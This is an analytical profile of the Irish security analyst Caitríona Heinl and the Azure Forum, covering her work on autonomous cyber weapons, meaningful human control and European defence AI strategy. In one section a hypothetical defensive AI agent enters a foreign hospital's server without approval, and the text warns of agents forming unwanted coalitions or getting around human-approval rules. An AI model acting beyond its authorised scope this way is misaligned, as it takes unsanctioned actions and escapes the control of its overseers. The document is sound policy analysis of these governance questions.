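# Caitríona Heinl and the Azure Forum on AI, Defence and Security in Europe

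## Who is Caitríona Heinl, and what is the Azure Forum?

Caitríona Heinl is a security policy analyst who founded and directs the Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy, a think tank in Ireland. She writes mostly for governments and officials. She has written about how states behave in cyberspace, the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, and, in the last few years, Irish defence and the country's small defence industry.

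Heinl is a lawyer by training and has specialised for most of her career in cyber diplomacy rather than AI. In cyber diplomacy, states try to agree on what they may do to each other's computer networks. Most of her texts on AI and autonomous weapons date from 2014 to 2021 and came out with publishers other than the Azure Forum, including a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, a think tank in Singapore and Oxford University Press. Her recent work at the Azure Forum is mainly about how Ireland should organise and equip its defence, and AI plays a minor part in it.

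### Career

Heinl studied commerce and law at University College Dublin and the University of Innsbruck, took a master's degree in international relations at Cambridge, and qualified as a solicitor in England and Wales and as an attorney in New York. According to the Azure Forum's profile *Caitríona Heinl*, she then led the work on EU justice and home affairs at the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank. While there, in 2011, she did legal research for a European Commission study on how to limit violent radical material online without new legislation.

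She was next a research fellow in Singapore at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University. There she worked on international cybersecurity and supplied policy analysis to the security secretariat in the prime minister's office. Policy Forum's *Caitríona Heinl* gives the dates as 2012 to 2018. That period probably includes a second job, since she transferred from RSIS to a university project on cyber risk and insurance, and she lists her work on that project under 2017 and 2018.

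Much of her work in Asia concerned confidence-building measures. These are practical steps, such as a direct line between defence ministries, that make states less likely to misread each other's actions in a crisis. In 2014 she spoke at a workshop in Brunei on a communications link for the defence ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. She later extended this concern to autonomous weapons, which act with little human direction, and spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2019 about how they affect stability between states.

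Back in Europe, she became co-editor-in-chief of *Directions* in 2020, alongside the political scientist Patryk Pawlak. *Directions* is an online platform for commentary and interviews on cyber and digital policy. It belongs to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project of the EU Institute for Security Studies. She still held the post in January 2022, according to the Azure Forum's *Latest News*. Pitt Cyber's *Caitríona Heinl*, an undated biography from after her time on the Commission described below, also lists her as co-editor. It is less certain whether she edits it today.

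Also in 2020, she was one of two consultants on a study for the Irish Department of Defence on whether it could set up a research, technology and innovation unit. The unit was set up in 2021. Heinl (2026), in *Designing Defence Industrial Governance in a Small EU Member State*, counts it among the signs of progress in Irish policy, so on this point she is judging a unit she helped prepare.

Her most prominent public role was on the Commission on the Defence Forces, an independent body that the Irish government set up to examine the size, structure and capabilities of the country's military. The terms of reference in the Irish government's *Commission on the Defence Forces* called for forces that could adapt to new threats and technologies, and included cyber, intelligence and space as areas to consider along with land, air and sea. Aidan O'Driscoll, a former head of the Department of Justice,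 chaired the group. The Irish Times' *Who is on the Commission on the Defence Forces* lists Heinl with retired Irish officers, a former senior civil servant, a Danish security researcher and a senior official of the Finnish defence ministry. Work began on 15 December 2020 and took 13 months, according to the Azure Forum's *Commission on the Defence Forces*.

The Commission published its report on 9 February 2022, about two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The report's "levels of ambition" for the Defence Forces have framed Irish defence policy since. Because the report was collective, it would be wrong to credit any one recommendation to Heinl.

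In April 2026, the Trinity Long Room Hub's *Behind the Headlines* (2026) listed Heinl as executive director of the Azure Forum and adjunct research fellow at University College Dublin's School of Politics and International Relations. She still headed the Forum at the end of August 2026.

### What the Azure Forum does

The Forum's published activities go back to December 2019, and its commentary series, *Strategic Insights*, started in June 2020. On its home page, the Forum calls itself Ireland's "first and only independent think tank" for recommendations on peace, security and defence. Whether that is true depends on how narrowly one reads the claim. The Institute of International and European Affairs, Heinl's former employer, also holds seminars on European security and defence, though it covers many other subjects.

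Heinl edits *Strategic Insights* with Alistair Cook of RSIS, according to the Azure Forum's *Strategic Insights Editorial Team*, so she has kept her connection to Singapore. The Forum also publishes longer policy reports and holds the Azure Forum Security Dialogues, monthly roundtables for officials, diplomats, companies and academics. Irish newspaper stories about its research covered drug smuggling after Brexit and corrupt port workers in the spring of 2022, and a proposed spaceport and a single Irish intelligence agency in 2023. The common theme, according to the Azure Forum's *About us*, is modern risk seen from a small, militarily neutral country with an open economy.

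The Forum takes no institutional positions on public policy. Each paper gives its author's views, and Heinl's February 2026 report has a disclaimer to that effect at the front. Her recommendations are therefore her own, and a headline about what "the Azure Forum" wants usually describes one contributor's views.

### Funding and the link to industry

The Forum is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that Irish non-profit bodies often use. It earns revenue from its services and puts any profit back into its work. It files financial information with Ireland's Companies Registration Office, but the Azure Forum's *Our core values and funding* names no funders and promises only that the Forum will "endeavour" to begin reporting its income by broad category as it grows. In an appeal for donations, the Azure Forum's *Membership and Support* thanks individuals, private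 foundations, corporations and government agencies in general terms.

The Forum's rules bar staff and trustees from accepting money that limits its research, and make the trustees its ethics body. "When required", a written agreement with a donor is to leave the choice of staff, methods and conclusions to the Forum. These rules are sensible, but without a list of funders an outsider cannot check whether they were followed for any particular report.

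The Azure Forum has a well-documented relationship with the Irish Defence and Security Association (IDSA), the trade body of Ireland's defence and security industry. IDSA's members include small Irish firms, multinationals and university departments. Since its founding in 2021, IDSA has commissioned the Forum to provide secretariat and advisory services. The Forum says it helped to establish and launch the association and has since helped to run it, including by supporting board and financial matters and membership growth.

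In the first note of her February 2026 report, Heinl discloses that she is a co-founding director of IDSA and that, through the Forum's support for the association, she has been an acting IDSA executive since July 2024. She adds that the opinions in the report are her own.

This matters for her work on industry because Heinl argues for a defence industry strategy that would bring local firms into the state's big purchases, and IDSA's members stand to gain if the state adopts one. She notes that "bodies such as IDSA" have recommended such a strategy, but her footnote cites an IDSA policy brief from September 2024 that she wrote herself, so IDSA's agreement is not independent support. She is open about the connection and her view may still be right, but it has to be judged on its evidence. The problem is much smaller for her writing on AI and autonomous weapons, most of which is older than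 IDSA.

### Four terms

*Emerging and disruptive technologies* (EDTs) are technologies such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems that people expect to change defence radically. The term is common in European defence policy. The European Defence Fund, which pays cross-border groups of companies and research bodies to develop defence technology, reserves part of its budget for EDT projects. Calling a technology disruptive is a forecast, because nobody can be sure that it is until armed forces have used it for a while. Governments therefore have to make decisions about EDTs before they know their effects.

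*Dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses. Much AI is dual-use. For example, image-recognition software that finds cracks in a bridge may also find vehicles in drone footage if it is trained on different data. Dual-use technology is especially important in Ireland, which has many civilian technology firms and no large arms manufacturer. A government that wants to support these firms or control their exports has to deal with products whose makers may never have thought of themselves as part of a defence industry.

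*Military AI* means any AI that armed forces use. Weapons that select their own targets get most of the public attention, but the term also covers software that plans supplies, predicts engine failures, sorts intelligence or defends networks. A rule for autonomous weapons would not affect most of these uses. Heinl has written far more about AI in weapons and cyber operations than about its everyday administrative uses.

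*Irish military neutrality* officially means "non-membership of military alliances and non-participation in common or mutual defence arrangements", wording that Heinl quotes in the 2026 report. This is narrower than the word "neutrality" suggests. It does not rule out a defence industry or advanced weapons, and Austria, another neutral EU state, has long had a developed arms sector. It also does not rule out all military cooperation. Ireland pays into the European Defence Fund and belongs to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for non-members. The European Parliament's *Neutrality in a changing Europe* (2026) notes that Ireland is one of four EU states outside any military alliance. The other 23 are in NATO. Because most EU members are NATO allies, Heinl asks whether deeper EU defence cooperation might amount to alignment in practice. The government says that cooperation at EU level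 does not depart from neutrality.

### The Forum's work on technology

Two items in the Forum's record directly concern new technology. The first is a seminar it held with the Belgian Embassy on 23 June 2022 about how the EU and NATO work together on hybrid threats, emerging technologies and cyber. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. About fifty people took part, according to the Azure Forum (2022). The speakers included the head of NATO's cyber and hybrid policy section, a unit head from the European Defence Agency, and officials from Ireland's departments of defence and foreign affairs.

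This was a strong panel for a young think tank in a country outside NATO, and it is decent evidence that the Forum can bring the relevant officials together. It is weaker evidence about the Forum's work on AI, because the newspaper coverage the Forum collected afterwards was about closer Irish cooperation with NATO on cyber and hybrid matters, and about the risk of more attacks like the one that crippled the Irish health service's computers in 2021.

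The second dates from 14 April 2026, when the Forum signed a memorandum of understanding with ADAPT, a research centre for AI-driven digital content technology at Trinity College Dublin. Trinity College Dublin (2026) announced that the partners would explore cooperation on the responsible use and governance of AI and other advanced technologies, the governance of cyberspace, and democratic resilience. They plan joint studies, workshops and conferences.

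Here AI governance is an explicit part of the Forum's programme. But the announcement is about society at large, emphasises misinformation and foreign manipulation, and does not mention armed forces. Heinl's statement that day was about giving the public reliable analysis. The memorandum may well lead to work on military AI, but so far it is a statement of intent, without named projects or a budget.

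Other recent events were about European and Irish security in general. In November 2025 the Forum held its first Dublin Peace, Security and Resilience Dialogue with the University of Notre Dame, to prepare for Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2026. The Forum gave the theme as the changed security environment and possible solutions. On 22 April 2026 Heinl sat on a panel at Trinity with Mark Mellett, a former chief of staff of the Defence Forces who chaired the Forum in 2021, and the geographer Rory Rowan. The question from the Trinity Long Room Hub was whether Ireland can protect itself in a time of drone warfare and cyberattacks.

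The following month she spoke in Cyprus, in a session on how the EU can secure itself and remain a credible partner abroad. Pawlak, her co-editor at *Directions*, chaired it. Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *EUSI Cyprus 2026* (2026) lists her on the programme with Federica Mogherini, the EU's former foreign policy chief. The same series of policy dialogues came to Dublin on 31 August and 1 September, alongside a meeting of EU foreign ministers, with the Forum as local partner. Heinl helped to open the Dublin dialogue, according to Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *EUSI Policy Dialogue in Dublin*. The European University Institute's *EUSI Policy Dialogue in Dublin, September 2026* (2026) lists the topics as the coming European Security Strategy, EU enlargement, hybrid threats, critical infrastructure and the lessons of Ukraine, but not AI.

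The Forum's publications follow the same pattern. The Forum lists fifteen commentaries from 22 March 2024 to 26 March 2026, and none has AI in its title. Two are by Heinl, one on Ireland's readiness for a threat to Europe and the other on the country's lack of a modern regime for the defence industry. In her February 2026 report, AI appears in a list of technologies that could change warfare, alongside quantum computing and alternative energy sources.

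### Her main texts on AI and defence

Only the entries with "Azure Forum" at the end belong to her work there.

- 2014: *Artificial (Intelligent) Agents and Active Cyber Defence*, NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence.
- 2015: *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, in two parts, RSIS.
- 2015: a chapter on the military impact of emerging technologies in the Asia Pacific, Palgrave Macmillan.
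- 2019: a policy brief on lethal autonomous weapons and what mediators might do about them, Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue.
- 2019: *Present day strategic questions related to AI*, Strategic Review.
- 2021: *Maturing Autonomous Cyber Weapons Systems*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security*, Oxford University Press.
- 2023: essays for EU Cyber Direct.
- 2023: written statement to the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Foreign Affairs and Defence, as executive director. Azure Forum.
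- 2026: *Designing Defence Industrial Governance in a Small EU Member State*, with AI in a minor part. Azure Forum.

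## Do existing international rules cover AI-enabled cyber weapons?

Existing rules partly cover these weapons. International law applies to what a state does in other countries' computer networks, whether a person or software makes the decision. But governments have not agreed how much of that decision a person has to make. They have debated this question for weapons that kill for more than a decade, in separate UN talks from those on cyberspace. Much of Heinl's work on AI is about issues that neither set of talks covers.

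Heinl writes here about autonomous cyber weapons, which are software that can select and carry out hostile actions in computer networks with little or no human direction.

### From network defence to weapons

Heinl (2014), in *Artificial (intelligent) agents and active cyber defence*, asked what happens when governments and companies hand part of their network defence to AI. Active defence means going after an attack instead of only blocking it. It ranges from setting decoys for intruders to breaking into the machines they use. The paper appeared in NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, the proceedings of a Tallinn conference on active defence.

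Heinl thought that defenders needed AI because intruders can compromise a system within minutes and go unnoticed for months, there is too much data for people to handle, and skilled staff were scarce and already burning out. But she worried about control. Drawing on the computer scientist Enn Tyugu, she warned that intelligent agents might misread a situation or a command, lose contact with their operators, or form "unwanted coalitions" that people could see only in part. Tyugu expected agents to be most efficient in groups, which are also the hardest to check.

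In the first part of her two-part report *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Heinl (2015) observed that cyber systems hardly came up in the new international discussions of autonomous weapons. She also found it unclear whether the Pentagon's 2012 directive on such weapons applied to operations in cyberspace, but the directive's scope clause explicitly excludes cyberspace systems. This exclusion supports her argument, because it means the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons deliberately left out cyber weapons.

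In the second part, Heinl found no good remedy. She expected a ban or moratorium to be extremely hard to enforce, because civilian companies were building much of the same technology, and she expected a treaty to be slow. She preferred frequent, regular reviews. She also listed technical safeguards, such as putting identifying marks in an agent's code, confining it to known platforms, and making it destroy itself if it loses contact, but conceded that malicious users might not comply.

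By 2021 Heinl was treating cyber security and autonomous weapons as one problem. Her chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security* is about maturing autonomous cyber weapons, and its subtitle refers to implications for both the cyber security and autonomous weapons regimes.

The fullest statement of the argument is a March 2023 essay, EU Cyber Direct's *Governance of Disruptive Technologies for International Peace and Security*. The essay has no byline, but Heinl may well have written it, since she had co-edited EU Cyber Direct's blog and it repeats the concerns of her signed work. Her authorship is unconfirmed. The core claim can be attributed to her either way, because she had already pointed to the missing cyber discussion under her own name in 2015. Only the essay contains the charge of inconsistency against some EU states and the verdict on the first REAIM summit, so it is safer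 to credit those to the essay than to Heinl.

### The claim, step by step

1. One UN process deals with state behaviour in cyberspace. It runs under the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and has produced voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Diplomats wrote these norms to be technology-neutral, so that they would still apply as technology changed.
2. Another process deals with lethal autonomous weapons. It runs in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.
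3. The Geneva talks are where governments debate meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real influence over a weapon's use of force. Its exact content is disputed.
4. An autonomous cyber weapon belongs partly to both subjects. It acts in networks, and it can choose its own targets.
5. Neither process has settled whether meaningful human control applies to it.

The essay complains that this last question had been open for nearly ten years, which is about right, since the Geneva discussions began in May 2014.

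Most of this holds up, but experts had already connected autonomous weapons with cyber operations. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2017), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, covers unintended interactions between systems and how hackers might attack autonomous weapons. This work did not lead governments to an agreed answer.

The fourth step is the weak one. The essay argues that autonomy can be a matter of software as well as of machines, so autonomous cyber weapons "could be Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems too". This seems to hold only where a cyber operation can kill, for example by disabling hospital equipment or air traffic control. Most cyber operations steal or delete data, or disrupt systems. An agent that wipes a ministry's payroll records may do great damage, but it is not lethal in any ordinary sense.

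Governments might still change the definition. RSIS (2025) reported that the Geneva group remained divided over whether it should include the word "lethal". Without that word, more cyber weapons could qualify, but negotiators would still have to decide whether corrupting data counts as engaging a target. The legal scholar Anderson (2017) has asked why people are in a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons but not cyber weapons, and also points out that the debate was never meant to cover every weapon that can act without an immediate human trigger.

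Heinl's underlying worry is that software might start or escalate a conflict that nobody chose, and a cyber operation can do that without killing anyone. Her case for human oversight therefore doesn't really depend on classifying AI-enabled cyber weapons as "lethal autonomous weapons".

### Does the law already apply?

The main objection to her argument is that existing international rules already cover AI-enabled cyber weapons. In 2013 a group of government experts agreed at the UN that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to how states use information technology. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026), the experts also recognised that state sovereignty and human rights apply. These rules apply whether a human or a program launches the operation.

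In an armed conflict, the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Heinl cites Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. A party to the protocol that builds an autonomous cyber weapon for use in war would have to make that check.

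In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, Haataja finds that autonomous cyber capabilities raise the same core legal issues as cyber operations in general. But autonomy, he argues, makes those issues more complex and raises the risk that a state will break the law, especially where AI makes the effects hard to predict.

According to the 2023 essay, each new technology will probably raise its own questions, even under norms meant to be technology-neutral. One could say this about any invention, so the claim matters only if someone can name a question that the existing rules leave open.

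### A defensive agent that leaves home

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to protect its network. The agent finds malware copying files to a command-and-control server, the machine attackers use to control their malware. The server belongs to a foreign hospital that doesn't know intruders are using it. The agent disconnects the infected computers. Then, without anyone's approval, it enters the hospital's server and deletes the attackers' tools.

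Disconnecting the computers is unproblematic, but entering the server raises legal problems. In her 2014 paper, Heinl relies on the analyst Irving Lachow, who found that breaking into another organisation's machines in response to an attack is generally illegal, and that a defender might violate the laws of several countries at once. Lachow was writing about companies, and a ministry would also have to consider international law.

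The international lawyer Oona Hathaway argues, in the chapter just before Heinl's in the same NATO CCD COE volume, that a forceful "hack back" violates the UN Charter unless the first attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack. Copying files falls far short of an armed attack, but deleting malware from a server is probably not a use of force either. The hospital's government could instead complain that the ministry had violated its sovereignty, though states disagree about what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace. The ministry would have trouble defending the intrusion as a countermeasure, because the law permits these normally unlawful acts only in response to another state's wrongdoing, and the hospital's country has done nothing wrong.

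Heinl takes up a doubt raised by the researcher Alessandro Guarino, who found it unclear whether a state is always responsible for a software agent that exceeds its task. This doubt seems weaker than she suggests. States already answer for soldiers and officials who exceed their orders, and it would be odd if a ministry could avoid responsibility more easily by giving the job to a program. Guarino's stronger point is that the agent's creators may not know in advance which system it will enter or how. This complicates any legal test that depends on what people knew or intended.

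Lawyers would therefore have plenty to work with after the event, but states have not agreed on an international rule about whether a person must approve the agent's move from the ministry's own network into someone else's. Diplomats in Geneva would discuss this sort of question if the agent were a drone choosing whom to shoot.

If the server also ran the hospital's drug-dispensing system, the agent's clean-up could crash that system and kill a patient, with the same code and decision as before. Even then, it is uncertain whether the agent would count as a lethal autonomous weapon, because "lethal" might refer to a weapon's purpose or to its actual effect. A rule that depends on what else the server was running would be of little use to the engineer who has to set the agent's limits.

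A more practical rule would let the agent act freely inside the ministry's network but require a person's approval before it acts on anyone else's. Heinl does not propose this, though it fits her 2014 advice to seek legal certainty before using AI for active defence. The agent would keep most of its speed, since many of the uses she lists, such as spotting intrusions and unusual behaviour, take place inside the ministry's own network. However, attackers could keep using the foreign server while the ministry decided whether to act.

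Such a rule would also work only if the agent could not get around it. Heinl ended her 2015 report by noting that governments promise people will always control these systems, but it is not certain that people will always be technically able to. Extending meaningful human control to cyberspace would settle states' obligations to each other, but it would not solve this technical problem.

### Are EU states inconsistent?

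The essay also criticises some EU governments for inconsistency. In Geneva, they want a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but in the First Committee they seem to prefer norms of behaviour to a treaty on cyberspace. The essay questions why binding rules would be necessary for one kind of autonomous system but not the other.

A government can favour a treaty on autonomous weapons and oppose a cyber treaty on Russian terms without contradicting itself, because the two sets of talks have different histories. RUSI's *UN Norms* traces the cyber negotiations to a 1998 Russian proposal for a binding agreement, which failed to win consensus. Many Western governments have long suspected that such a treaty would help states to control information.

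Heinl's own early work supplies another defence. In 2014 she argued that a ban on such tools could be close to impossible to enforce, and that cyber capabilities in particular are hard to stop anyone from creating. Code is easy to copy and hide, and inspectors cannot count it as they might count missiles. If she was right, norms may be the best that anyone can get in cyberspace, and the governments under criticism are behaving much as her earlier argument would recommend. (She was nearly as doubtful about a ban on physical autonomous weapons, so this does not fully rescue their enthusiasm for a treaty in Geneva.)

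The criticism is valid where the two areas overlap. A government that wants binding rules on human control of autonomous weapons but only voluntary norms for cyberspace has to decide which position applies to an autonomous cyber weapon.

### What governments have done since

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Fifty-seven states supported the REAIM call to action, according to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

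The EU Cyber Direct essay described the call to action as a positive step and the support of four permanent members as a very good sign. The call also invited states to develop national frameworks for military AI, which the author had wanted. The essay's reservation was that some EU members, including Ireland and Austria, did not endorse the call, so Europe had no common approach. *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* (2023), a critique in Opinio Juris, argued that the summit had left the meaning of "responsible AI" ambiguous. That ambiguity matters because a state can sign up to responsible AI without accepting any particular degree of human control.

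Ireland soon joined a different text, the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The government has told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that it endorsed the declaration in November 2023 and attended the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024. It said that losing human control over the use of force would create unacceptable risks to civilians. So Ireland was willing to endorse a non-binding document on military AI, despite its absence from the REAIM text. But its stated concern is with force and civilian harm, and the agent on the hospital server might involve neither.

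Of the texts so far, the Political Declaration comes closest to what Heinl asks for. As first issued in February 2023, it recommended that states design military AI so that they can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. This advice covers military AI capabilities in general, so it can apply to a cyber agent whether or not the agent is lethal. But the declaration is a non-binding list of good practices, and switching off an agent after it misbehaves is a weaker safeguard than approving its actions beforehand.

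Support for the REAIM summits has since declined. About 60 states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. France and Britain signed but the United States and China did not, leaving two permanent members of the UN Security Council in support, down from four in 2023.

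The Hague summit also led to a Global Commission, a group of experts asked to clarify what military AI is and how states could govern it. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report's advice may influence governments but does not bind them.

In the cyber talks, the working group that had met since 2021 finished in July 2025, and states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. This gives them a useful place to discuss autonomous cyber weapons, but it is doubtful that they will use it that way. A human-control norm for cyber operations would be new, and Digital Watch recorded that states disagreed in the earlier discussions over whether any new norms were needed, though many wanted thematic groups to work on putting norms into practice.

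States have made more progress on autonomous weapons. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee, which also oversees the cyber talks, adopted a resolution on them for the third year running, with 156 states in support, according to de Silva de Alwis's *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches* (2026). The Geneva group had a mandate to work out elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

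The group was due to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. A binding instrument will be hard to get because the group works by consensus and the United States and Russia have both resisted one.

None of these steps closes the gap that Heinl describes. An instrument negotiated in Geneva could close part of it, if the negotiators leave "lethal" out of the definition and state that it covers software acting only in networks. They may well do neither, because each change would widen a text on which the major military powers already disagree. Even if they did both, a rule on the use of force would probably not cover an AI agent that quietly deletes files from a foreign server, and that case would fall to the Global Mechanism.

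## How should European governments prepare for military AI when its effects are uncertain?

While diplomats negotiate international rules, governments still have to decide which AI their own armed forces should buy, test and use. *Disruptive Technologies in Security and Defence*, an essay on EU Cyber Direct's blog, recommends that each government approach these decisions by writing its strategy first and then building its innovation programmes on it.

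The essay is undated but probably comes from 2023, since it cites American intelligence assessments from early that year. Like the March 2023 essay on governance, it has no byline, and Heinl may or may not have written it, so the framework is best credited to the essay.

The "known unknowns" of the subtitle are questions that officials know they cannot yet answer. For example, AI may shorten the time leaders have to respond in a crisis, but nobody can say how much this would raise the risk of accidental escalation. Governments have to act before they have the answers because, by the author's estimate, the policies they are now adopting will lay the foundations for at least the next 20 to 30 years.

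### Strategy before innovation

The author puts the steps in order of priority:

1. Write an overall strategy for EDTs in security and defence. It should cover how to develop and adopt them, and how to protect against hostile uses.
2. Decide which technologies to deal with first. NATO, for instance, chose AI and data.
3. Write a separate defence strategy for each technology, such as one for AI and another for space.
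4. Monitor critical dependencies, meaning the foreign components and suppliers that the armed forces could not easily replace.

Governments can build on these steps with innovation measures such as defence innovation funds, accelerators (programmes that help start-ups turn an idea into a product) and a fixed share of the defence budget for EDTs. The author also endorses advice from NATO's outside experts that defence ministries should improve their staff's understanding of technology and have a policy for recruiting and keeping technically skilled people. The author considers this advice especially important because governments often neglect it.

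In the author's view, strategy comes first because governments can hardly make effective policy on a technology before they understand what it might do. For example, a ministry should have some idea of how AI affects deterrence before it decides what to build. A more practical reason, which the author does not give, is that a ministry that opens an AI fund without a strategy will probably receive proposals for whatever local firms already make. It could end up with five projects on drone navigation and none on protecting its own networks.

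The weakness of this order is that armed forces learn a lot about a technology by trying it. A ministry that waits for analytical clarity before funding trials may wait a long time. The author also worries about delay, and quotes Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, who warned that Europe must invest heavily in defence innovation or become "defence irrelevant". A government can follow both pieces of advice by running small, cheap trials while it drafts the strategy and saving the large commitments for later. The EU itself opened the European Defence Fund's first call for projects in 2021, a year before it had its current defence strategy.

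### Who has a defence AI strategy?

In the March 2023 essay, EU Cyber Direct reported that France seemed to be the only EU member with a dedicated defence AI strategy. Britain had one too, and South Korea and Singapore had frameworks or guidelines. Many other countries had national AI strategies that said little about defence.

The claim about France was roughly right, depending on what counts as a strategy. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, dates the French strategy to April 2019 but also describes a German concept paper on defence AI from the same year. The claim is now out of date because the Dutch defence ministry has a data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, and the Spanish ministry adopted an AI strategy in 2023. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and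 Paoli, 2025) describes efforts to govern military AI as "mushrooming" at every level, including national strategies.

France is still well ahead of most European governments. In March 2024 it announced plans to redirect €2 billion of its 2024–2030 defence budget to AI, and in May it set up a defence AI agency with a budget of €300 million.

Ireland does not appear to have published a defence AI strategy. Its national AI strategy, published in 2021 and updated in 2024, is mainly about the economy and public services, which is the pattern the essay criticised.

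The essay's other complaint, that the EU had no cohesive defence AI strategy, still seems fair. The EU has several partial measures, but none sets out what member states' forces should or should not use AI for. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military equipment together, has an action plan for AI in defence. Clapp describes three of its projects: a shared pool of defence data, a study of what would make a military AI system trustworthy, and groundwork for a common way to certify such systems. In its 2025 defence White Paper, the Commission also promised a technology roadmap that would begin with AI and quantum computing.

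NATO fills part of this gap with an AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, whose aims include responsible use and protection against hostile AI. This gives the EU members in NATO a common starting point even if they have written nothing of their own. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are neutral or non-aligned, lack that starting point, so the case for a national strategy is strongest for them. This is a better argument for an Irish strategy than the one in the essay.

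The call to action from the first REAIM summit encouraged states to share good practice on military AI. The essay's author pointed out that this would be hard if many states had no official framework to share. The author had seen the same problem in early diplomacy on cyberspace, where states learned that they first needed national frameworks and named points of contact.

This is plausible, but too pessimistic about what a state without a strategy can offer. Its army could still explain how it tested a drone or why it rejected a product, and other armies might find that more useful than a list of principles. Having frameworks also does not guarantee that states will share what they learn. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), found that states reforming how they buy military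 AI were working alone, without shared lessons or even a common vocabulary.

### The EU measures behind the framework

The author relies on three EU measures. The Strategic Compass of March 2022 is the EU's plan for security and defence over the following decade. It acknowledges that the EU needs to better understand how states use emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) and where Europe depends on others for them. It also calls for structured information exchange and joint "horizon scanning", a systematic search for early signs of change. The framework is largely an attempt to turn these aims into a programme for a national ministry.

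The Observatory on Critical Technologies is the model for the fourth step. This European Commission body identifies technologies critical to space, defence and civil security, and the weak points in their supply. In February 2023 it announced that it had found risks in autonomous systems and electronic components, and specialists then drew up plans to reduce them. According to Clapp, its first report is classified, and a second was nearly finished in April 2025. Secrecy makes sense because a list of Europe's weakest supply chains would be useful to an enemy, but a small company choosing a chip supplier cannot consult the findings. The author suggests that states could create national versions of the Observatory. A small state would probably do better to use the EU's results and check only its own equipment.

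The EDF reserves between 4% and 8% of its annual budget for EDTs, and its first round gave them a little over 5%. Successful projects with an AI element included cyber defence tools, land vehicles that work with and without crews, and "frugal learning", which trains AI on very little data. The Fund started with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, so the reserved share is roughly €320 million to €640 million for all EDTs. France plans to spend several times that on defence AI alone. The EDF can encourage companies from different countries to work together, but it cannot replace national budgets.

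The EDF's rules also contain one of the few binding European requirements on military AI. Research on autonomous weapons must involve meaningful human control, and weapons that select and attack people without it should not qualify for funding. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt. The rule is limited because states still dispute what meaningful human control is, and a government that pays for a weapon itself does not have to follow the EDF's conditions.

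### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks, but it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators reasoned that national security remains a responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

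The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use technology. If a firm sells image-recognition software to both a roads authority and an army, the Act can still apply to the civilian product. A separate version built only for the army is outside the Act, even though an error in it could do far more harm.

Member states must therefore decide for themselves how much testing, documentation and human oversight their military AI needs. International law limits how they may use it, but does not set an acceptable error rate or specify who should check it. Clapp notes that some experts expect the Act to influence the debate on military rules. A defence ministry could borrow from the Act or write its own rules, but if it does neither, it has no EU standard to fall back on. This is probably the strongest reason for a national defence AI strategy.

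### Will the strategies last?

A strategy for a fast-moving technology may be out of date before it takes effect. This seems to be a real problem, since NATO revised its AI strategy after only three years. The new version emphasises the rapid adoption of technologies such as generative AI, which produces text and images. The March 2023 EU Cyber Direct essay had already predicted that AI strategies would go through several revisions, as the first cyber strategies had. Such frequent revision is hard to reconcile with the hope, expressed in the other essay, of laying foundations for 20 to 30 years.

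A strategy's rules about who approves a new system, who tests it and who can switch it off may last much longer than its forecasts, because the rules do not depend on how the system works. A forecast of what AI will do for artillery, for example, may be wrong within a year. Clapp illustrates the difficulty of forecasting with tanks, which armies had in the First World War but only used to their full potential in the Second, once they had worked out new tactics. A ministry should therefore keep its forecasts short and put them where it can easily replace them.

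The framework also calls for a separate strategy for each technology, which fits poorly with the author's own evidence. To show how uncertain EDTs are, the author quotes the American assessment that breakthroughs may come from technologies combining in ways that people cannot foresee by studying "narrow science and technology areas". A ministry with one team for AI and another for biotechnology might well miss a danger that arises from both. The overall strategy could deal with such combinations, but the author does not say that it should.
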